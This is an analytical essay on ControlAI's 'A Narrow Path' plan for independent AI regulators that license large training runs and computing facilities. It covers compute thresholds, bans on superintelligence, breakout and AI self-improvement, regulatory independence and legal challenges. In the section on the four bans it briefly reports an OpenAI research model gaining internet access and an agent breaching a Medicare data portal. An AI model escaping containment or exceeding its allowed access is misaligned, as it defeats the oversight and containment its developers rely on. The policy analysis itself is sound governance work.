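# A Narrow Path's proposal for independent national AI regulators with licensing powers

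## The plan and the regulator's place in it

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing the development of superintelligent AI for at least twenty years. The campaign group ControlAI published it in October 2024, and a later edition in April 2025. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks. *A Narrow Path* argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one could end in human extinction. Much of what it asks governments to do depends on a new independent AI regulator in each country. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, would need the regulator's permission before training a large model. Operators of large computing facilities would also need a licence.

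ControlAI is a non-profit that works on security risks from advanced AI. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House office collecting ideas for a national AI plan, ControlAI says it had earlier made recommendations for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, criticised the draft EU AI Act and campaigned against deepfakes. The London Futurists podcast interviewed Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and executive director, in *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) credit *A Narrow Path* to Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport.

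A year before *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) sketched a rougher arrangement in *Taking control*. One major country would cap the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a model. Developers above a set level of computation would register with the government, where a small team would watch for danger and could order a halt. The government would occasionally run drills to test whether the halt worked. *A Narrow Path* keeps the power to halt but also requires developers to ask permission before they proceed.

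### Three phases, six policies

The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, because rivalry between states or a rogue developer could otherwise cause the national rules to collapse. Phase 2, Flourishing, uses the time gained for scientific work on measuring intelligence, engineering AI that is safe by design, and building transformative AI that people still control.

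The regulator belongs to Phase 0, which contains six policies:

1. States prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.
2. They prohibit AI systems that can break out of the environment in which their developers run them.
3. They prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, a ban that covers systems found by mathematical optimisation and leaves alone the code that people write themselves.
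4. They allow a system into use only if its developer can give a valid justification of its safety.
5. They license large training runs and large computing facilities, and so hold down how generally intelligent AI systems can become.
6. They sign a treaty that commits them all to the same red lines.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the result as "defense in depth", in which one rule may catch what another lets through.

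These policies need the regulator to different degrees. Licensing needs somebody to grant and refuse licences, and a safety justification is worth little unless somebody competent can reject it. A legislature could write the three prohibitions as ordinary crimes and leave them to prosecutors and courts, but a court would struggle to notice in time that a model is close to breaching one, or to say what counts as a breach. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who went through all six policies at a policy sprint in June 2025, found the definitions vague and the rules on capabilities technically unsound. If that is right, whoever applies the bans would decide much of what they cover. The treaty binds states and needs a regulator only indirectly, because each signatory has to enforce the red lines at home.

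### What the terms mean

Under this plan, licensing makes an activity unlawful until a public authority permits it, which is stricter than requiring registration or reporting. An independent regulator is a public body with legal powers. Neither ministers nor companies can direct its individual decisions, but parliament can still change the statute that governs it.

The licences apply mostly to compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and a count of FLOP measures the total computation in a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or data centre can compute. A compute threshold is an amount of either above which a legal duty applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the April 2025 edition's licensing thresholds as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^17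 FLOP/s for a facility.

A facility running continuously at the facility threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years and two months, to perform the 10^25 operations at which a model becomes licensable. Finishing the same run in a hundred days would require a facility nearly twelve times as fast. A single data centre that could train a licensable model in a practical time would therefore be well over the facility threshold, and the regulator would have two chances to notice the run.

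Training compute serves as a proxy for a model's capability, which is harder to measure. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and Scholefield and colleagues describe training compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. They also report the objection that this correlation is an empirical pattern, not a law of nature. The EU also uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but crossing it there brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under *A Narrow Path*, a developer who crossed it without a licence would be breaking the law.

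A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Other industries with dangerous products rely on safety cases. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator only has to decide whether it is convincing.

### The argument for permission in advance

Most law on dangerous products leaves people free to act and punishes or compensates afterwards. The case for doing something else with frontier AI runs roughly like this:

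- Losing control of a very capable AI could be irreversible, so a penalty after the harm comes too late.
- The danger can arise during training, before any release.
- Competition keeps companies from stopping on their own.
- Therefore a public authority must be able to refuse permission before training begins.

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how soon it might come. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that some experts believe it could result in human extinction. The argument requires only that the possibility be serious and the damage irreversible. Barnett and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, make a more modest argument. Once a dangerous system is in use, they write, regulating it will take far more invasive measures and "may not be possible at all".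 Someone who doubts the extinction scenarios could still accept this, because nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied.

The claim about training is more contested, at least as ControlAI presents it. Its White House submission holds that superintelligence is a threat from the moment someone creates it, and that companies intend to hand AI research over to AI systems, after which no company or country would be in control. On this view, a rule that applies only from release comes too late to prevent the threat. Salib (2026) counters in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, for much the same reasons that humans do. If so, runaway self-improvement inside a laboratory is less likely than most models of the risk assume. Salib still wants regulators to redouble their attention to the other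 risks.

A simpler reason to examine a model before release is that it could be stolen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites theft alongside the harm a system's own capabilities could do, and proposes that compute thresholds trigger audits or other risk assessments before a training run starts. Only developers who submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems. This proposal is close to ControlAI's licence but does not rely on self-improvement, so the case for early scrutiny does not depend on Salib's argument.

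ControlAI's *Our Campaign* describes an arms race, driven by large technology companies, towards AI at least as intelligent as humanity. The group's later *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), co-written by Miotti, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. This is decent evidence that a company can dismantle a safeguard it adopted voluntarily, but weaker evidence about why, since the report as relayed does not show that pressure from rivals was the cause.

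The plan's premise that companies cannot stop alone because others will carry on may also apply to countries. Scholefield and colleagues list competitive pressure between states among the reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. A national regulator could bind every firm in its territory and still leave its country at a disadvantage to a rival. The plan addresses this with the treaty and the institutions of Phase 1. The case for a regulator in any one country therefore depends on other countries following, or on its government judging the domestic risk serious enough to go first.

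Even someone who accepts all the premises may ask what the regulator would base its decision on. A Narrow Path says that nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before building it. The UK's testing institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and a regulator deciding before the training run would know even less because it would have no trained system to test.

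Before the plan, Miotti and Wasil argued that developers should bear the burden of proof and supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Uncertainty about a model's safety would then count against the applicant. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with the view of a researcher named Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous to justify a pause, and who wants tests convincing enough to do so. If developers bear the burden and the science of evaluation does not improve, the regulator might refuse every large training run for years, in effect banning them.

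Someone could accept most of the argument in *A Narrow Path* but support a more limited policy. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments preserve their ability to restrict AI in case they come to believe that further development poses unacceptable risks. For this, they would need to know where the chips are and be able to shut down what runs on them, but they would not need to require licences today.

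### From plan to request

In 2025 ControlAI turned the plan into a short brief that legislators could act on, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, with versions for different countries. Its central proposal is to turn existing AI safety or security institutes (AISIs) into independent regulators with the authority to license developers and enforce bans. Several governments set up these institutes after the Bletchley summit. They test advanced models but usually have no power to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the British institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory mandate to do so.

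Governments could give the institutes this power more easily than they could create a new agency. The institutes have staff who know the models, and governments had committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to building them up. The brief relies on those commitments, arguing that governments had agreed to intervene against severe risks while company promises remained voluntary. It does not mention that the institutes see models because companies let them, and that companies might well show less to a body that could forbid them to train, unless the law compelled them.

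ControlAI adapted its wording to the audience. In the general brief, licensing is meant to ensure that models are safe. In the American version, ControlAI wrote that models must not pose risks to the American public or national security. In its submission to the White House, ControlAI called on Congress to give the American institute a permanent statutory basis and move it out of the Department of Commerce, though it accepted in a footnote that the institute might stay there or go to another department.

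The general brief and the White House submission both omit the plan's upper limits on computing power. The April 2025 edition prohibits training runs above 10^27 FLOP and facilities above 10^19 FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but the two documents give only the lower thresholds at which licensing begins. The general brief also does not ask for the treaty, while the White House submission ends by urging an international deal.

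By 2026 a ban on superintelligent AI had replaced the licensing regulator, which was central to the 2025 briefs, as the main demand. In August, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opened with the claim that the world can prevent the risk of extinction by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. It listed more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters, compared with 24 MPs and officials on the campaign page of early 2025. In a TIME article that September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot.

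Legislators were moving the same way. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills for a ban in both the United States and Britain. The MP Alex Sobel put forward the British bill, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Licensing was still part of the British debate. At an event in Parliament that same month, speakers called for licensing requirements for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*), which is most of what the 2025 brief had proposed.

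The change is more in emphasis than in substance, since a prohibition on superintelligence was the first of the six policies from the start. It makes the message simpler but leaves more unsaid about enforcement. A developer won't announce that its next training run will produce a superintelligence, and may not know that it will. Somebody has to decide that a system is too close to superintelligence before it is finished, or even begun. The 2024 plan gave this job to the licensing regulator, and a ban without one would have to give it to somebody else.

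## What the regulator would license and what it would ban

Under ControlAI's 2025 briefs, the regulator would license large training runs, large computing facilities and the applications that developers build on licensed models. It would also enforce four bans on dangerous kinds of AI, which apply to models of any size. The briefs mostly use numerical thresholds to determine who needs a licence, but they define the bans in words, and the wording differs between versions.

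### Three licences

A developer would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the general brief, ControlAI asks applicants for a detailed plan to reduce the risks, in line with what companies promised at the Seoul summit. The plan must include procedures for shutting down a system whose risks turn out to be unacceptable. The American version doesn't mention the summit and ties the plan to the model's intended use. ControlAI does not specify how good the plan has to be. It also describes licensing developers but applies the threshold to the model, so it is unclear whether a developer could train a second model under the same licence. The briefs mention "general intelligence benchmarks" as another trigger but don't name a benchmark or a score.

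A Narrow Path would require a compute licence for any data centre or cloud provider with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP/s. Licence holders would have to keep track of their chips and check who their customers are, as banks do with account holders. If a developer rented chips for an unlicensed training run, the regulator could then ask the provider who the developer was.

Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence. Approval is automatic if the application does not make the model significantly more capable. In the American version, ControlAI limits automatic approval to applications substantially similar to ones already licensed. Developers must also declare the purpose and sector, and they still need sector-specific approvals. According to a footnote, a company might otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for a single narrow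 use.

The application licence may matter more than the other two. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how OpenAI's o1 model improved on its predecessors through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and through more time to think about each question. Developers can also surround a model with other software, or run dozens of small models in parallel. Much of the gain from these methods does not appear in the underlying model's training compute. An application licence could catch these gains if someone measures capability before and after an upgrade. The briefs do not assign anyone to do this, and the licence will catch very little if developers may decide for themselves that an upgrade is insignificant.

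The application licence also covers only applications of licensed models. *Beyond the Threshold* gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of ControlAI's threshold. A little further training on specialised data could give it harmful abilities in some domains, and would cost many orders of magnitude less than the original training. Neither the training licence nor the application licence would apply to this model, so the regulator would have to rely on the bans.

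### Counting the FLOP

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format, so about a hundred of these chips, a number a university could own, would reach the facility threshold. A site of that size would need about three years for a licensable training run if every chip ran at its rated speed throughout. Chips run slower in practice, and at 40 per cent of rated speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, the job would take nearly eight years. To finish in a hundred days at that speed, a developer would need about 2,900 chips.

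The compute licence therefore covers sites far too small to train a licensable model at any useful speed. The low threshold makes it harder for a developer to hide a training run by spreading it over several sites, but it also means that many operators who will never train anything large have to track hardware and vet customers.

The briefs don't specify a number format, though a chip's rated speed depends on it. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a site with sixty of them is under the threshold at 16 bits but over it at 8. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about Anthropic's training compute. The regulator could fix this by adding one line to its rules that specifies the format.

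Deciding which operations belong to a training run is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or to try a technique that the developer later abandoned. If a model goes on learning after release, its training might never end. And if a licensed model discovers a much more efficient design, someone has to decide whether a small model built to that design also needs a licence. Each of these questions has several possible answers, and a company close to the threshold will prefer the ones that keep it below.

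### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also defends thresholds as a first filter. A first filter can be rough, but the threshold has to be lower than the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. An older estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, is threefold. For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the two rates give:

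| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold gain a year | FLOP needed, sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the sixfold rate, after two years a site just under the facility threshold could train this model in about eighty days, with its chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Neither the site nor the developer would need a licence. At the threefold rate, this would happen about a year later. Both rates are averages, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall faster or slower than the table suggests.

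Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most of its Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the plan's upper limit of 10^27 FLOP, so the limit would not have stopped them. They may still be above the licensing threshold, but a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would fit under 10^25 in about fifteen months at the sixfold rate, or about two years at the threefold rate.

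In the forum thread, backslashN called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, that the strongest may have used more compute, and that the amount needed for the more dangerous capabilities is what matters. The reasoning seems right to me, but nobody has published that amount.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes the opposite complaint, that 10^25 FLOP is too low. A draft safety bill that Anthropic wrote uses the same threshold, and Sacks puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", Sacks wrote in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,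 Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. Both complaints can be true, because more small companies cross the threshold with unremarkable models as budgets grow and chips get cheaper, while better algorithms let others build capable models below it.

ControlAI replies that a board within the regulator would set the thresholds and could lower them as algorithms improved. To keep covering models of the same capability while algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the board would have to cut the training threshold to below 3 × 10^23 FLOP within two years and lower the facility threshold too. The regulator would then license more and smaller firms every year, which is what Sacks fears. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, it would grow about a millionfold over the plan's twenty years, though progress might slow if the largest experiments stopped.

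In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour argue against a ban on new American data centres partly because better algorithms would let companies run stronger models in existing ones. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model that may have cost $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73. The example also counts against any fixed compute threshold, since better algorithms would let companies train stronger models without exceeding it.

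### Licensing the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on their spending. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this trigger to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Once a company is covered, the regulator can also look at risks that no single model creates, such as careless handling of algorithmic secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

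Anthropic's accounts give a rough test of the rule. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are not the same as research spending, but the rule may well not have covered Anthropic in 2023, and it would cover the company now by a wide margin, however few FLOP its next model takes.

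The rule would never cover a company that spends $50 million on reproducing last year's frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan can accept this, since they mainly want governments to learn about the risks at the frontier. ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence, so it would also need a rule that applies to models. A spending trigger would work well alongside the training licence, but not in place of it.

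Anthropic favours measuring what models can do. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI. ControlAI's bans cover similar subjects.

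### Four bans

The four bans repeat policies from the 2024 plan. They prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, systems without a safety case, AI breaking out of its designated environment, and AI improving other AI. The briefs add that a safety case must be robust and cover the system's capabilities of concern. The breakout ban covers even authorised use of outside systems or networks if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe by design. The ban on AI improving AI applies to all systems, but particularly to those that people did not write directly.

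A developer that breaks a ban could lose its licences and its AI systems. Elsewhere in the briefs, ControlAI lists unauthorised replication among the capabilities to prohibit, but none of the four bans mentions it.

Some of the drafting is loose. The American version forbids development "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which taken literally permits only the systems that nobody can show to be safe. ControlAI's British version words this correctly. The breakout ban also differs between versions. Under the general brief, AI must not "be able to" escape, so a regulator could act on a test result. The American and British versions ban only the escape itself, so the regulator may have to wait until one happens.

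Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 show why this matters. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access. In June, one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Both would probably count as breakouts under any version, but the general version might also make models of similar ability illegal even if they had never escaped. A model's ability to escape also depends on how good its containment is, so the regulator would have to specify the test environment.

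The ban on AI improving AI is harder still to reconcile with current practice. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development that August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On a literal reading, this is an AI system developing other AI systems, and so is the common practice of training one model on data that another has generated.

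Taken literally, the bans would probably leave the regulator no current frontier model to license. Even a developer that kept AI out of its research would need a robust safety case, which evaluations alone may not be able to support. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, but a regulator might not find them robust so soon after a containment failure. Some supporters of the plan would welcome a halt to licensing frontier models, but it would not fit ControlAI's promise that countries could still enjoy the benefits of practical AI.

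A regulator could read the ban on AI improving AI more narrowly. ControlAI describes the target elsewhere in the briefs as "autonomous self-improvement", which might allow Claude to write code that engineers direct and review. But the regulator would need to say how much supervision is enough. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in trying to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to get round it. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Theirs is narrower, so that safety research can continue, but they would still rather count too much than too little.

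### Superintelligence as a legal term

The ban on superintelligence has the clearest purpose but the least usable definition. ControlAI does not say which humans a system must surpass, or at how many tasks. Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems, but do not call it a superintelligence. Their own definition is a system powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity", and a court could be sure that a system met it only after the system had done so.

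Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernández (2025), a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* that such a rule cannot take effect until it is too late. Nuclear treaties set limits on things that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and Hernández argues that an AI ban should likewise name the capabilities that come before the catastrophe, perhaps autonomous replication or systematic deception. Hernández warns that policymakers will otherwise fall back on compute caps, which companies will learn to get around.

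ControlAI's other three bans attempt this. They name things that might lead to a loss of control, but nothing as definite as a weight of plutonium. Adding a number does not always help. Anthropic's draft bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To apply those thresholds, someone would still have to predict what the model will do.

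Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that capabilities can serve as a trigger. Dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and a developer whose legal duties begin only when it finds one has a reason not to look. ControlAI's safety-case requirement partly addresses this problem, because a developer can't make a safety case without looking for dangerous properties.

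Licensing also reduces the problems caused by vague definitions. A company that applies for a training licence gets a decision before it spends money on training, and the regulator can explain what it considers too close to superintelligence. Small developers below the thresholds don't apply for a licence, so they would have to work out for themselves whether their models were illegal.

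## Independence and the power to enforce

Companies could gain or lose a great deal of money from the regulator's decisions, and their governments may want them to win an AI race. ControlAI therefore wants the regulator to be independent, but its 2025 briefs provide for some kinds of independence much better than others.

### Independent of whom?

A regulator is not independent of ministers if they can dismiss its leaders for unwelcome decisions, even if it takes no instructions from them. It also needs independence from industry. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate, can happen through lobbying and job offers, or because officials spend their days with people from those companies. Whoever controls the regulator's budget can also put pressure on it by threatening cuts. And a regulator without its own experts has to rely on companies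 to tell it what their models can do.

ControlAI's American brief gives its most detailed account of the regulator's independence from ministers. A panel of commissioners serving staggered terms would lead the regulator. The president would nominate them and choose the chair, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. ControlAI prefers to place the regulator outside the Commerce Department. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

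In the British brief, ControlAI places an independent regulator "under" the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A regulator can have a sponsoring ministry and still be independent. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is sponsored by the same department, and a statute lets it make its own decisions. But ControlAI does not say who would appoint the British AI regulator's leaders, when a minister could dismiss them, or whether ministers could give them instructions. The general brief does not cover these points either.

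Only the American brief proposes a way to fund the regulator. Companies would pay it fees, as drug makers pay the Food and Drug Administration, which ControlAI recommends as a proven form of "industry partnership". Fees would protect the regulator from politicians who wanted to cut its budget, but a handful of frontier developers might provide most of its income. If the fees came from licence applications, refusing a licence could also reduce the regulator's future income. Congress could reduce both problems by setting the fees in law and charging them on computing capacity, whether or not the owner gets a licence.

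It is hard for a regulator to be both expert and independent of industry, since many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. ControlAI would start with the staff of the existing AISIs and add a Scientific Advisory Group, which in the American version would recruit from universities such as MIT and Stanford. None of the briefs restricts shareholdings, research funding from AI companies, or moves between the regulator and the companies.

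The advisory group would only advise, but the board that sets the thresholds would also define the capabilities that matter for licensing and could order the shutdown of a model or application. This board is called the AI Safety Board in the general brief and the AI Security Board in the other two. Experts would staff the American board and consult industry, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. ControlAI does not say who would appoint these experts or whether the commissioners could overrule them, which is a large gap because the board could shut down a company's main product.

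### What the regulator could do to a company

The penalties vary between documents:

- Under the 2024 plan, the regulator could stop a training run or a whole project and permanently revoke licences. It could have teams fired and individuals prosecuted. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.
- In the general brief, ControlAI would let the regulator take away the licences of a developer that breaks a ban, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. The board could order shutdowns.
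- In the American and British briefs, the board's shutdown order is the only sanction.

A regulator limited to shutdown orders could do little to deter developers. If the worst outcome of an illegal training run is losing the model, a company might reasonably take the chance. None of the briefs mentions fines, so even the regulator in the general brief would have no mild penalty for a data centre that kept poor records.

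The harsher penalties have their own difficulties. A criminal court will expect a precisely defined offence, and ControlAI has not yet defined superintelligence clearly enough to justify a prison sentence for building it. An auction of a dissolved company's assets would have to exclude the model weights, or the buyer might continue the company's work.

Somebody also has to carry out a shutdown. A commenter on the online summary of *A Narrow Path* worried that developers and computing providers would hesitate to shut systems down when doing so would cost them money. The commenter suggested giving the regulator the switch and letting companies sue for damages if it ordered a needless shutdown, but concluded that the plan already expects something like this once chips have suitable controls built in. The threat of damages would protect companies from careless orders but would also make the regulator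 hesitate.

### The American commission after Trump v. Slaughter

The American design assumes that a president cannot simply replace the commissioners. That assumption became very hard to defend in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held, six to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it set up independent commissions.

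The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. It found that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, investigates companies and penalises them in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), adds that, in the Court's view, any agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power. A regulator that refused licences and shut down models would clearly be exercising executive power.

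The Court made one exception, for the Federal Reserve, as DLA Piper explains in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to leave a Federal Reserve governor in office while her case continued. The majority relied on the country's long tradition of protecting central banks from political interference. An AI regulator founded in the 2020s could hardly claim such a tradition.

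ControlAI's brief did not explicitly ask for protection against dismissal. It used the Securities and Exchange Commission as its model. In Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission*, Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, notes that the SEC's statute has no express clause on removal. He thinks presidents could already dismiss members of commissions without such a clause at will.

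The balance between the parties is no safer. A president can dismiss the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty. Unless the statute fixes a quorum, Kelliher writes, a five-member commission can operate with one member, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has done so for more than a year. Courts might also strike down the rules on party balance and staggered terms, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026). Giving the power to ControlAI's board would not help much either. The Court left open whether a president can directly remove lesser officials, but the president can tell the head of the agency to do it.

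The ruling can be defended on democratic grounds, because this regulator could forbid one of the country's largest industries to build its next product, and voters ought to be able to hold somebody responsible for that. But a president who wanted American companies to stay ahead of China could dismiss any commissioner who got in the way.

Congress could still use tools such as fixed quorums and supermajority votes, which the Congressional Research Service mentions. These could force the president's party to win over a member of the other party, but they would slow decisions. For AI licensing, Congress could require four votes out of five to grant a licence or raise a threshold, while letting two commissioners order a temporary halt. Empty seats would then make it harder to license a model. Because training without a licence would be illegal, a president who wanted the industry to grow would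 have a reason to keep the seats filled. However, a commission without a quorum could not revoke a licence or bring a case, and Kelliher thinks a president could challenge the quorum rule in court.

### How a ministry stopped two models

A government can halt a model without a licensing law or an independent regulator. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *The Captured Exception*, the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic's chief executive a one-page letter saying the company would need an export licence before any foreign national, including its own non-citizen engineers in California, could have access to the models. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch off both models worldwide, and it had done so by midnight. The department had held no hearing and published no rule that Anthropic could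 have consulted beforehand.

Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, it had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, over many rounds of talks before the administration was satisfied. Anthropic was in effect making a safety case to officials who had not published a standard for judging it. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the administration's new voluntary testing scheme in similar terms, since the government used it within weeks to shape the release of two leading models.

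Under a licensing regulator, Anthropic would have applied for a license before training and known what evidence it had to supply. Much of the argument over classifiers could have taken place before customers depended on the models. A regulator could also have based its order on the dangerous uses, whereas the letter was based on the user's nationality.

But the regulator would have had to decide the same technical question, whether the classifiers worked, on much the same evidence. Unless Congress removed its export powers, the Commerce Department could also still send such a letter about a licensed model. After *Slaughter*, a president could threaten to dismiss the regulator's commissioners if they didn't stop the model. ControlAI's briefs don't give a company a hearing, a deadline or an appeal when the board orders a shutdown. On paper, Anthropic would have had little more protection from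 the board than it had from the Commerce Secretary.

### Free speech and the safeguards it may require

Several proposals would fill this gap. An article in War on the Rocks, a security-policy outlet, calls on Congress to create a narrow emergency power that requires written findings, strict time limits, a proportionate response and judicial review. The policy group ARI proposes letting the government issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review.

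Such safeguards might also help a licensing law survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The case for *A Narrow Path* rests on irreparable harm, but experts disagree about when that harm might occur, so the government would find it hard to prove that the threat is immediate.

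A court might well treat a training licence as ordinary industrial regulation, because running thousands of chips looks more like operating a plant than publishing a book. The regulator's legal position would be weaker if it used the ban on AI improving AI to stop researchers from publishing a training method. Restrictions on model weights and source code fall somewhere in between.

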